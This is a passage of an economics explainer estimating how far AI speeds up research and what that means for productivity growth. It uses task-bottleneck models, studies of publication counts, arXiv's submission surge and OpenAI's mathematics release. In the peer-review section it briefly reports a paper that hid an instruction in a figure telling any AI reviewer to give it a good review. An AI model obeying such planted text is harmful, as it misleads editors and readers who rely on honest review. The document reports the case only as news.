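| θ | Modest gains | Three tasks infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| Falling without limit (fixed proportions) | 1.41 | 2.0 |
| −3 | 1.43 | 2.4 |
| −1 | 1.46 | 3.6 |
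| −0.5 | 1.47 | 6.6 |
| 0 | 1.50 | No limit |

θ hardly matters when the gains are modest. Varying it only moves the result between 1.41 and 1.50, a smaller difference than the error from getting a single task's speedup wrong. If AI turned out not to speed up coding at all, for example, the 1.41 would fall to 1.24. Measuring the tasks well is therefore more important for estimating AI's current effect on research than pinning down θ. If the gains are extreme, θ matters more than almost anything else, because it determines whether very fast coding and analysis double the speed of research or increase it much more.

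The gains on different tasks also depend on one another. At θ = −1, infinitely fast coding alone would speed the team up by a factor of 1.56, and infinitely fast analysis alone by 1.38. Both together give 2.37, more than the 2.16 from multiplying the separate gains, because speeding up one task removes part of what limits the gain from the other. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb reach a similar conclusion in the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026). Automating one task changes the return to automating others, so a firm may have reason to automate several at once even if none would be worth automating alone.

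### Better machines and more machine tasks

Jones's full formula separates two kinds of progress in AI: machines can get better at the tasks they already do, and they can take over tasks from people. It needs five numbers:

- *γ*, the automation share before the change
- *s*, the machines' cost share before the change
- *λ*, the factor by which machines become more productive, averaged over their tasks
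- *ρ*, the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do afterwards
- *b*, which depends on θ as before

The new automation share, *γ′*, is 1 − *ρ* × (1 − *γ*). The speed-up per dollar is:

*speed-up = [s × (γ′ ÷ γ) × λ^(−b) + (1 − s) × ρ]^(−1/b)*

The first term in the brackets stands for the tasks machines do after the change, and the second stands for the tasks left to people. Better machines shrink the first term. Automating more tasks shrinks the second term but increases the first, because machines then do more of the tasks.

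If machines become infinitely productive but take over no new tasks, *ρ* is 1, the first term disappears, and the speed-up is (1 − *s*)^(−1/*b*). With a machine cost share *s* of one third and θ = −1, the speed-up is (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25.

This factor of 2.25 is the product of two gains of 1.5. The laboratory no longer has to pay for its machine tasks, so the same budget buys 1.5 times as much human work. And because the machine tasks no longer limit progress, each unit of human work produces 1.5 times as much of it.

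But AI can replace only part of that third. If it does only half of the machine tasks, and those tasks account for half of the machine spending, infinitely good AI frees a sixth of the budget. Each of the two gains is then a factor of 1.2, so research becomes 1.44 times as fast.

For small improvements, a simpler rule is that a 1% gain in the productivity of all research machines speeds up research by about *s* percent, here a third of a percent. The rule overstates the gain from large improvements, because the machines' cost share falls as they get better.

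Suppose instead that machines take over every human task without getting better on average. If they already did half of all tasks, the speed-up is (*γ* ÷ *s*)^(1/*b*), or 1.5 squared, which is again 2.25. If they take over only a quarter of the human tasks, the speed-up is 1.19.

Both figures are probably too high at first. The formula applies the average advantage that machines have on their existing tasks, a factor of four per dollar in Jones's example, to every newly automated task. But machines start with hardly any advantage on a task that has only just passed the adoption test.

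### What a tenfold speed-up would take

Jones also asks what it would take to make research ten times as fast, since the industrial revolution raised economic growth by a factor of roughly 10 to 20. With infinitely productive machines, the first term of the formula is zero and the speed-up is:

*[(1 − s) × ρ]^(−1/b)*

At θ = −1 and *s* = 1/3, this reaches 10 only if *ρ* is 0.47 or lower. AI must therefore take over about half of today's human research tasks before a tenfold speed-up becomes possible, however good it is at the tasks it does.

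Beyond that point, the required productivity falls quickly as AI takes over more tasks. If machines do half of all tasks at the start and AI takes over 60% of the human half, machines have to become about 100 times as productive. This falls to about 11 times if AI takes over 80% of the human half, and to 4.4 times if it takes over all of it. An AI that does nearly all research tasks fairly well would speed up research more than one that does a third of them extremely well.

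The threshold of one half is much less certain than it looks, because it depends on θ. Infinitely good AI would have to take over only 30% of human tasks at θ = −0.5, but 73% at θ = −3.

How easily AI can reach the threshold also depends on the field. In pure mathematics, better reasoning could be enough, but in drug development and particle physics AI would also need robots.

### How economists estimate θ

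The most direct estimate for research comes from Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, who in 2019 studied how team members' abilities combine to determine the impact of their papers and patents. The more a strong researcher's results drop in teams with weaker colleagues, the lower θ must be. They analysed hundreds of scientific and technical fields separately, found a negative θ in all of them, and put the median at about −1.

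That estimate comes from differences between people. Jones argues that the same analytic principles apply to machines, which may be true, but nobody has shown that the number is the same for them. Slow experiments may hold back fast data analysis much more or much less than a weak co-author holds back a strong one. Co-authors can also help with each other's tasks, which equipment such as a charging rig can't do.

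Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on computing power, staff, pay and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering 27 company-years. Computing became much cheaper relative to pay over this period. The share of company budgets spent on computing should therefore have fallen if research needs computing and people in nearly fixed proportions, but risen if one can easily replace the other, because companies would have bought much more computing.

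The estimate of θ depends on how computing is measured. For raw computing power, a 1% fall in its relative price went along with about 2.6% more computing per employee, which corresponds to a θ of about 0.6 and means no bottleneck. But experiments have to grow with the models. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted how many experiments a company could afford at close to the size of the largest models, the response to price was about zero, which corresponds to fixed proportions.

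The second result rests on especially weak data. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for the computing used for research at only one company in one year, and they applied the same ratio to all the others. This assumption makes the number of large experiments a company can run constant in their data. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong, and they don't consider either version clearly correct.

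Estimates from fields other than research don't settle the question either. A θ of −3 fits the developers in the GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues, but it describes the path from code to a software release. According to *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, one estimate of how easily machines replace workers in American manufacturing corresponds to a θ of about −0.4. At that value, the battery team's speed-up with three infinitely fast tasks would be about 9 instead of 3.6. The paper also quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate for AI research.

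Jones also proposes checking, without a regression, whether progress exploded when machines became vastly better at an important research task. Statistical software is enormously better than hand calculation, yet economics doesn't seem to advance ten times as fast as it used to. This suggests a low θ, but the questions may also have become harder over the same period, in which case θ could be higher than this history implies.

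Experiments would give a better estimate. Jones suggests AI benchmarks built around a complete research result, in which researchers vary how much of each task gets done and observe how the result changes. Until someone does this, −1 is a reasonable central value, but anyone who estimates very large gains should also report the results for −3 and −0.4.

### Reorganising research around the cheap tasks

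In Jones's model, a laboratory can change how much it spends on each task, but the list of tasks is fixed. Real laboratories can also change their methods. Whitfill and Wu mention that researchers can save computing power by designing experiments more carefully or by running small ones first. *The Novelty Bottleneck* points to Gustafson's law, which describes how much more routine work people can do in the same time, whereas Amdahl's law describes how much faster a fixed project gets.

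Suppose the battery team could replace a third of its experiments with simulations. These experiments take 40 hours a week, while writing the simulations would take 80 hours without AI, so the team never considered switching. When AI makes coding 2 times as fast, the simulations also take 40 hours, and the team gains nothing by switching. When coding becomes 10 times as fast, the simulations take 8 hours. At that coding speed, the team's research becomes 1.59 times as fast with the old methods and 1.82 times as fast with the simulations.

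A ceiling that assumes today's methods will therefore be too low if AI makes another method practical, but only if that method works. If the simulations predict poorly how cells age, the team will have wasted the 8 hours and will still have to run the experiments. In drug development, regulators also require certain trials, so a company can't replace them with a model's predictions. The objection is strongest in computer-based fields, where researchers can change their methods within days without anyone else's approval.

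Even without new methods, θ may not stay constant. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the benefit of better AI can weaken if AI helps with only some parts of research and if human work, chips or data become scarce. Using a value measured while AI does little of the research could then overstate the benefit when it does a lot.

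*Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) shows how this can happen. At first, machines replace people at the steps machines can do, so people and machines look like good substitutes. Once that is done, people do only the steps machines can't, and people and machines become complements. If machines can eventually do the remaining steps too, they become substitutes for people again. Data for the whole American economy give some support to the first part of this pattern. One study found that machines have become worse substitutes for workers since the 1980s, though other studies found the opposite.

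### Automating part of a task

Growiec's model also explains why a speed-up factor for a task can be misleading. In the model, a task has two steps, and more of one can't make up for a lack of the other. Within each step, people and machines are good substitutes. If machines can do only the first step, their progress makes human work on the second more valuable. Human work then receives a growing share of the income from the task and eventually limits output. If machines can do both steps, the human share falls towards zero and output keeps growing as the machines improve.

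Growiec uses photography to illustrate how much can change when the last human step is removed. Kodak automated parts of its work for decades and employed up to 145,300 people. Instagram, founded by a team of fifteen, let people share pictures without any human work on the company's side, and sold for over a billion dollars two years later. The comparison is loose, since phone makers took over much of what Kodak did.

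The battery team's data analysis could work the same way. Suppose 48 of its 60 hours go to cleaning data and calculating, and 12 to interpreting the results. If AI does the cleaning and calculating instantly but people still spend 12 hours on interpretation, analysis becomes 5 times as fast and can't get any faster. Suppose people also still do a fifth of the work in coding and literature. The team's speed-up at θ = −1 is then 1.9, compared with 3.6 if AI did all three tasks completely. With fixed proportions, it is 1.7 instead of 2.0.

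AI also increases the demand for the remaining human work. At θ = −1, the team would do best to run about three times as many analyses as before. A person still has to interpret each one, so interpretation would rise from 12 to 37 hours a week. Someone who looked only at those hours might conclude that AI had made the researchers slower.

The last part of a task can also be the hardest to automate. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) estimates how much human labour an AI model replaces as developers increase its size, data and training. For the simple task of sorting items into two classes, a small model replaced 80% of the labour and a medium one 91%. With 500 classes, returns fell quickly. Increasing training steps by 1% raised the share of labour replaced by about 0.5% at small scale, but only about 0.1% at medium scale.

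An estimate that extrapolates from past gains should therefore account for how much human time each task would still take if AI did its part instantly. If a fifth of the original time would remain, the task can become at most 5 times as fast with its present methods, however much AI improves. If no human time would remain, the current speedup can't be used to predict where the gains will stop.

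## Testing whether more output means more knowledge

The battery team's speed-up of 1.41 raises productivity in the economy only if the extra work produces knowledge somebody can use. Nobody can count knowledge directly, so economists usually count papers, patents or experiments, and these counts can rise even when knowledge doesn't.

Suppose the team tests an additive at three temperatures. It can publish the measurements as one paper or as three. It probably also has old results that never seemed worth writing up. If AI makes writing almost effortless, the team might go from 4 papers a year to 10 without running any more experiments. Some of the new papers would be useful, since a report that an additive doesn't work can save other teams from testing it, but knowledge would not have grown by 150%. Counts of patents and experiments can mislead too, because a company can spread one invention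 over several patents and some experiments are botched. Easier analysis also adds false findings to the total.

Castellacci and colleagues compare five measures of research productivity and find that three have risen: papers per researcher, the share of citations going to AI-assisted work, and people's speed in experiments on writing and coding. The other two, novelty and the number of breakthroughs, have not kept pace. However, the main studies they cite for novelty and breakthroughs appeared between 2011 and 2023, too early to test the effect of language models. Those studies show that the gap between output and progress existed before today's AI, but they can't show whether AI is widening it.

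### Scientists who use AI

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, a widely cited 2026 study by Hao, Xu and colleagues in *Nature*, analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations.

A language model classified each paper as using AI or not, based on its title and abstract. Its classifications matched those of experts well (0.875 on a scale where 1 means no errors). It found 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total, and scientists counted as users if they had published at least one. The most common methods were older kinds of machine learning, such as programs that recognise patterns in images. A scientist who used a chatbot without mentioning it in the title or abstract counted as a non-user.

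Counting scientists as AI users if any of their papers used AI makes users look more productive even if AI has no effect on their output. If 0.75% of papers used AI at random, a scientist with 30 papers would have a 20% chance of counting as a user, and a scientist with 3 papers would have a 2% chance. Large, well-funded groups are also more likely to include someone who knows machine learning. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, so they think AI itself contributes, though they say they can't fully establish cause and effect. Matching early careers also doesn't correct for the fact that scientists who publish more later have more chances to count as users.

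The study's results for the papers were less favourable. Another language model placed each paper in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together, and batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less of this space than batches of other papers. AI papers make up less than 1% of the total, so this figure doesn't measure a loss of topics across science as a whole. Papers that share a method also share vocabulary, which may make their questions look more alike than they are.

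Papers that cited the same earlier work cited one another 22% less often when that work used AI, a sign of less engagement between scientists. Hao and colleagues think that many scientists are working on the same popular problems without building on each other's work, which leads to duplication. If so, some of the additional papers add little knowledge. However, the papers that cited a given AI paper covered a slightly wider range of topics than those that cited a non-AI paper, so a single AI paper doesn't seem to narrow the work that follows it.

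In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied more recent tools by following the same scientists over time. They searched the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints for wording typical of AI and counted authors as adopters from their first such paper. Compared with similar authors who hadn't adopted AI, adopters then posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on the biology server bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities.

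These gains are far smaller than a factor of 3.02, as expected if selection explains part of the larger figure, although the two studies cover different kinds of AI. Selection probably still affects these gains, because an author can only "adopt" AI in this study by posting a paper, so the comparison tends to start when the author is productive. The data also end in June 2024, before AI agents became common.

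Until then, AI probably helped scientists most with writing. The battery team spends 15% of its hours on writing up and coordination. Even if AI did all of that work, the team could produce only 18% more papers with the same amount of research in each. To produce 36% more, the team would also have to save time elsewhere or put less research into each paper.

Kusumegi and colleagues found some evidence of weaker papers. Longer words and sentences were associated with a higher chance of reaching a peer-reviewed journal or conference among preprints written without AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted ones. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Reviewers can no longer rely on complex, polished prose as a rough sign of careful research.

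The same study found that AI users read and cite more widely. They were 12% more likely to cite books, and their references were about four and a half months newer and slightly less well known. This is consistent with the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found, because scientists can read widely and still choose similar problems.

### More papers to check

arXiv, the server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post most of their preprints, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and a record 40,363 in September 2026. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, the September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support requests. Volunteer moderators look over each submission. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado* (2026) puts their number at 150 to 300, which works out at roughly 135 to 270 papers each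 for that month.

On 1 October, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month as a stopgap. October's total still rose to about 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One possible reason is that a joint paper counts only towards the uploader's limit (The Insider, 2026), so co-authors can take turns uploading.

Some of the growth must come from research that AI has made faster. But arXiv also reports more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more single studies split into several papers. In a statement quoted by Gault (2026), Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says a relatively small share of authors takes up much of the moderators' time, so other authors' papers can wait days or weeks. An estimate of the speed-up for a whole field should subtract this lost time, which authors miss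 if they measure only their own speed-up. According to Cohen (2026), SocArXiv, a server for social science papers, turned away most papers about AI for about three months, partly to relieve its moderators.

Submission counts can also be misleading. Woit (2026), in *Looks Like it is Happening…*, searched arXiv for theoretical particle physics papers and found 1,137 for January 2026, 73% more than a year earlier. The search dated papers by their latest revision. Dating them by original submission reduced the increase to 13%.

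Peer review takes much longer per paper than moderation. If all of the roughly 20,000 additional papers a month went to journals, and two reviewers spent six hours each on every paper, a single round of review would take 240,000 hours a month, the full-time work of about 1,500 researchers. The real burden is smaller because many preprints never go to a journal, though some go through several rounds. Castellacci and colleagues cite a simulation of such a surge in which the first researchers to use AI benefit, but acceptance rates then fall for everyone, and junior staff at less prestigious universities lose the most.

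AI could take over some of the reviewing, but authors have already tried to manipulate it. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a published paper with a hidden instruction in one of its figures for any AI reading the paper to give it a good review. The letters were tiny and the same colour as the graph. The publisher has since retracted the paper.

### Mathematics after solving became cheap

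On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results, so the number of manuscripts is nearly twice the number of groups. If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, each group took the equivalent of about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which is still very little for a research problem.

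A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release came with a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. It also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

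Formal checking can be fast. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and that formalising and verifying the solution took another 17 hours.

People take much longer to work out which results matter and what they mean. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through thirty manuscripts in his own area, number theory. Seven seemed relevant, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another mathematician found even the list of abstracts overwhelming.

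A month before the release, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that solutions are only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Mathematicians value hard problems partly because working on them produces new methods, connections and questions. If AI supplies the answers without these, the number of solved problems rises faster than understanding. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, denied that the release advances mathematics at all, according to *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* in The Indian Express.

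Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, instead said that the release began "a new era" for mathematics and mathematical physics. He has a good case. Once a proof shows that a conjecture is false, nobody has to spend years trying to prove it. People can also use a result without following its proof, as a company does when it adopts a faster algorithm. Mathematicians can study and simplify the proofs later.

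How much additional research output contributes to growth depends in large part on who does the next piece of research. People need to understand earlier results to build on them, so hundreds of unread proofs won't help them much, whereas correct results may be enough for AI. While automation is partial, anyone estimating the effect on growth should count both the results and the time people need to absorb them.

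### A result that MIT disowned

In 2024, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper by a doctoral student at MIT, seemed to provide the evidence that studies of publications lack. According to the paper, a large American company had given an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in its materials laboratory. With the tool, the scientists supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and developed 17% more new products. The paper appeared to trace AI's effect from the laboratory to the market. Two prominent MIT economists praised it.

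In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research, and asked arXiv to withdraw the paper. It didn't say what was wrong, citing student privacy. The figures are worthless as evidence, even as a rough guide, because nobody knows whether they describe anything that happened. For the same reason, they don't show that AI had a smaller effect than the paper reported.

The numbers were plausible, which probably helped the paper spread. Readers also couldn't check them, because the paper didn't name the company and the data weren't public. Anyone estimating the gains from AI can limit the effect of such papers by repeating the calculation without the most striking study. Suppose five studies report gains of 4%, 6%, 8%, 10% and 44%. Their average is 14.4%, but without the last study it is 7%. The median falls only from 8% to 7%, so it is the safer summary when one result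 is far higher than the rest.

### Better measures of progress

The most direct way to test whether a finding is true is for somebody else to repeat the work. Repeating everything would cost too much, but a random sample is enough for a rough estimate of the share of findings that hold up. If 12 out of 20 hold up, the true share is probably between 40% and 80%. The sample has to be random because researchers would otherwise tend to offer their strongest results. Replication can't show whether anybody needed the finding.

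Later use is a better guide to value than the amount of output. Hill and Stein's study of AlphaFold is a good model because it follows the predictions into basic research and early drug development. Counting protein structures would have understated AlphaFold's effect if the count covered only structures solved by experiment, since the rate of those barely changed, and overstated it if the count included the more than 200 million structures AlphaFold predicted. But later use takes years to appear, so it can't yet be used to judge the AI agents of 2026.

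A laboratory can calculate its cost per validated result much sooner. As an illustration, suppose the battery team spends $2.25 million a year and reports 10 additives that extend a battery's life. With AI, it spends $2.4 million and reports 16. Another laboratory tries to replicate each finding, at $15,000 per finding.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | 10 | 16 |
| Findings that hold up | 7 | 8 |
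| Research budget, including AI | $2.25 million | $2.40 million |
| Cost of repeating all findings | $0.15 million | $0.24 million |
| Research budget per reported finding | $225,000 | $150,000 |
| Total cost per validated finding | $343,000 | $330,000 |

The team gets 1.5 times as many reported findings for its money, but only 1.04 times as many validated findings. It should define a finding before it starts using AI, for example as an additive that extends battery life by at least 10%. Otherwise it could gradually lower its standard as small results become easier to produce.

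If an estimate starts from a speed-up that only measures output, the correction is:

*corrected speed-up = speed-up per dollar × (share of findings that hold up with AI ÷ share that held up before)*

With modest gains on single tasks, the battery team had a speed-up of 1.24 per dollar, before counting the cost of AI. If the share of its findings that hold up falls from 70% to 60%, the corrected speed-up is 1.06. At about 56%, AI brings no gain. But if the team uses AI to catch its mistakes and 80% of its findings hold up, the corrected speed-up rises to 1.42.

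## Converting faster research into productivity growth

To turn a corrected speed-up into economic growth, an estimator needs the ideas production function. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, use a version that in words comes to this:

*TFP growth = a constant × research effort ÷ A^β*

Here *A* is the level of TFP, which stands in for existing knowledge. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers could keep TFP growing at a constant rate forever. If β is 3.1, research effort has to grow by 3.1% a year to keep TFP growing at 1% a year.

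Bloom and colleagues estimated β by comparing how fast research productivity fell with how fast TFP grew. They divided American spending on research and other intellectual property by the earnings of college-educated men to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. This number rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, but TFP growth didn't rise with it. TFP growth per researcher fell by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. TFP grew by about 1.5% a year, so β is a little over 3.

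They made similar estimates for narrower kinds of progress:

| What improves | Yearly fall in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|
| TFP of the US economy | 5.3% | 3.4 |
| Density of computer chips | 6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 6.2–9.9% | 4.5–7.2 |
| Soybean yields | 4.4–7.3% | 3.8–6.3 |
| Sales of listed companies | 11.1% | 1.1 |

Chips have by far the lowest β, which means that each percentage point of progress made the next one only slightly harder. But chip density grew by about 35% a year, so research productivity still fell quickly, and doubling density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

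The figure of 3.4 comes from the 2017 version of the paper. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) expresses the published estimate as returns to research (1 ÷ β) of about 0.32. This gives a β of about 3.1, the value used below.

### A one-off gain

Suppose every research team in the economy became 1.41 times as fast, like the battery team, and then improved no further. Suppose also that progress is proportional to research effort, and that TFP would otherwise grow by 1% a year. TFP growth then rises at once to about 1.4%. But knowledge now accumulates faster, so research also gets harder faster, and the extra growth shrinks. It disappears when *A^β* is 1.41 times what it would have been without AI. Therefore:

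*eventual rise in TFP = speed-up^(1/β)*

For a speed-up of 1.41 this gives 1.12, so TFP ends up about 12% higher.

| Years after the speed-up | TFP growth per year | TFP compared with no speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41% | the same |
| 10 | 1.27% | 3% higher |
| 20 | 1.19% | 6% higher |
| 50 | 1.07% | 9% higher |
| 100 | 1.01% | 11% higher |

Half of the extra growth is gone after about 17 years. A common shortcut, 0.69 ÷ (β × growth rate), gives 22 years, but it is accurate only for small speed-ups.

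This is a level effect, because TFP stays higher but growth returns to 1%. Output rises by more than TFP, because higher productivity makes it worthwhile to invest in more equipment. In the US, 1% more labour raises output by 0.6%, according to Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. With that figure, output per worker would eventually rise by about 20%.

Even very large speed-ups in research have small effects on productivity. If research permanently became ten times as fast, TFP would eventually be only 2.1 times as high as it would otherwise have been, with about half of that gain arriving in the first 13 years.

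The speed-up of 1.41 is also a generous estimate, because it measures progress per hour. Bloom and colleagues measure research effort in dollars divided by wages, so unless research budgets grow, the battery team's speed-up per dollar, 1.24, fits their β better. A speed-up of 1.24 raises TFP by 7%. With the illustrative correction for findings that don't hold up, the speed-up is 1.06 and TFP rises by only 2%.

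Progress may not be proportional to research effort, since researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a β of 2.4 if progress is proportional to effort raised to the power of three quarters. TFP growth then initially rises to only about 1.3%, but TFP still ends up 11% higher. Duplication therefore affects growth in the next few years more than the eventual level of TFP.

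### A gain that continues

Suppose AI makes research 5% more productive every year. Effective research effort then grows by about 8% a year instead of 3.1%. Dividing by β gives long-run TFP growth of 2.6% a year, about 1.6 percentage points more than before. This growth effect builds up gradually, with TFP growth reaching about 1.5% after ten years and 2% after twenty.

If research speed rose 5% a year for seven years, research would become 1.41 times as fast. If the improvement stopped then, TFP would again end up 12% higher and growth would return to 1%. Sustaining the higher growth rate would require research to be 5.5 times as fast after 35 years and about 130 times as fast after a century.

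Partial automation may not be able to deliver that. If literature work, coding and analysis were infinitely fast and bottlenecks were of medium strength, the battery team could work at most 3.6 times as fast. If its speed grew by 5% a year, it would reach that ceiling in 26 years. If the same ceiling applied to all research, TFP would eventually be about 50% higher, which is a large increase in its level but not a lasting increase in its growth rate. For growth to stay higher, AI would have to keep taking over tasks or people would have to keep finding new ways to organise research.

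AI might also have to make up for slower growth in the number of researchers. If research effort grew by 1.5% a year instead of 3.1%, TFP growth would gradually fall to about 0.5%. AI would then have to make research about 1.6% more productive every year to keep TFP growing at 1%.

### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

All of these results depend on β. A speed-up of 1.41 would eventually raise TFP by 41% if β is 1, but by only 7% if β is 5.

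According to *Estimating Idea Production*, the estimate for the whole economy is reliable only if additional research effort raises TFP growth. This assumption is hard to test, and the paper points out that the raw US data don't particularly support it. Research effort rose steadily while TFP growth stayed flat or fell. We would see this pattern if research kept getting harder, or if most TFP growth came from something other than research.

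Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tried to separate these explanations with data on American firms from 1977 to 2021. They compared research spending with patents, and patents with growth in sales per worker. Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose. When a firm spent 1% more on research, it received about 0.26% more patents at the start of the period and 0.48% more by 2016. The link between patents and growth didn't weaken either. But the growth that firms had in common regardless of their patents fell, especially after 2002.

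If Fort and colleagues are right, the extra growth from faster research may fade more slowly than the table shows, while something else continues to hold the economy back. But their evidence is limited, since patents cover only some ideas and a firm may spend more on research because it already expects to invent something.

The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* suggests several possible causes of the drag on growth. Ideas may spread more slowly from leading firms to others, slower labour force growth may mean fewer start-ups, and large firms may use political connections to hold off competitors. Having many more ideas from AI wouldn't remove these obstacles.

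In American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, the returns to research spending rose sharply, but new technology also became obsolete faster because of stronger rivalry between firms, according to a study abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025). A firm whose new battery replaces a competitor's slightly worse one gains all of those sales, while the economy gains only the difference in quality. If AI speeds up every firm's research, firms will replace each other's products sooner, and adding up their separate gains would overstate the gain to the economy.

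A β of 3.1 is still a reasonable central value, because it summarises how research effort and TFP have moved together over a long period. But anyone using it should also report results for lower and higher values, and shouldn't treat a slowdown in TFP as proof that ideas have run out.

### From a few fields to the whole economy

The calculation so far gives every field the same speed-up, but AI may speed up software research a great deal and clinical research very little. Suppose the fields with a speed-up of 1.41 account for 30% of TFP growth and the others do not speed up. TFP growth then rises from 1% to about 1.12% at first, and TFP ends up about 3% higher instead of 12%.

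Great progress in one field can also add little to economic output if the economy spends little on that field's products. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, and in Charles Jones's model an infinite amount of it would make the country only about 2% richer, because people would still have to build houses, drive trucks and care for patients. Balsinde (2026), summarising a presentation of the model, specifies that the example covers the tasks software does now. The gain would be larger if software took over tasks that people do today.

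Conversable Economist reports another of Jones's illustrative calculations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, but GDP rises by only 19%.

The same reasoning applies to faster research. With a β of 0.2, a speed-up of 1.41 in chip research would eventually make chips 5.6 times as dense as they would otherwise have been, whereas the same speed-up would raise soybean yields by only 6–9%. But the economy wouldn't become 5.6 times as productive, because chips are only one of the many things it needs. As they become cheaper, their share of spending can also fall, which reduces the value of further improvement. American farming is an extreme case. After more than a century of mechanisation, it accounts for only 0.8% of GDP, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*

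### From discovery to use

A discovery raises productivity only when somebody uses it. New medicines must first go through clinical trials and approval. If the battery team finds a good additive, a manufacturer still has to test it in full-sized cells, adapt its factory and persuade customers to change their designs.

Past inventions spread slowly even without trials or approval. Inference Magazine gives these examples:

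| Invention | Start | Later milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power | First commercial power station, 1882 | Electricity overtakes steam as the main source of power in the US, 1920 | 38 years |
| Microprocessor | On sale in 1971 | Computers visibly raise US productivity, mid-1990s | About 25 years |
| Electric light and home computers | First household use | Half of households have them | About 30 years each |

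Steam engines added only about 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth for twenty years, then 0.38 points a year for the next twenty. Self-driving cars are a more recent case. Jones notes that more than 20 years have passed since DARPA, the US military's research agency, held its 2005 contest for driverless vehicles.

Delays postpone the gains but don't necessarily make them smaller. Suppose every discovery takes 15 years to reach the economy. Twenty years after the speed-up of 1.41, TFP would be only 2% higher, compared with 6% if firms used discoveries immediately. A forecast for the next decade might reasonably show almost no gain from faster research even if the eventual gain is large.

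The delay varies a lot between fields. A software company can give its users a better algorithm the same day, while a power company may keep a generator for decades before replacing it. AI may also shorten some delays by helping engineers adapt factories or helping companies prepare applications for approval. It can do less about how long it takes to learn whether a drug harms patients, or how long a machine lasts before it wears out.

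### Research or ordinary work

Leaders of some AI companies expect faster science to be AI's greatest contribution. Epoch AI argues that most of AI's value will instead come from automating ordinary work, both before and after AI can do everything a researcher does.

Epoch AI estimates that formal research accounted for only about a fifth of the growth in US output per hour between 1988 and 2022. Output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year over that period, and total factor productivity (TFP) grew by about 0.8%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 percentage points of this annual growth to research that private firms paid for. Epoch AI adds a similar amount for public research, citing an estimate by Fieldhouse and Mertens that it accounts for a quarter of TFP growth. The total of 0.4 points is half of TFP growth. More equipment contributed about half of the growth in output per hour,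 and better management, experience on the job and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest.

These figures also affect the calculation with β, because Bloom and colleagues attribute all TFP growth to research effort. If research accounts for only half of TFP growth, a speed-up of 1.41 initially raises that growth from 1% to 1.2%, rather than to 1.4%, and TFP ends up about 6% higher.

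Epoch AI's comparison for the US shows that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times the effect of 1% more research. Epoch AI also expects AI to be capable of many ordinary jobs before it can take over research completely, because a researcher such as a medical scientist also handles samples, operates instruments and works with colleagues. It judged that AI could do only 6 of 14 typical tasks of medical scientists through abstract reasoning alone. That assessment dates from the time of GPT-4.5. Today's agents can also use computers and carry out long projects, but they still can't do the physical work without robots.

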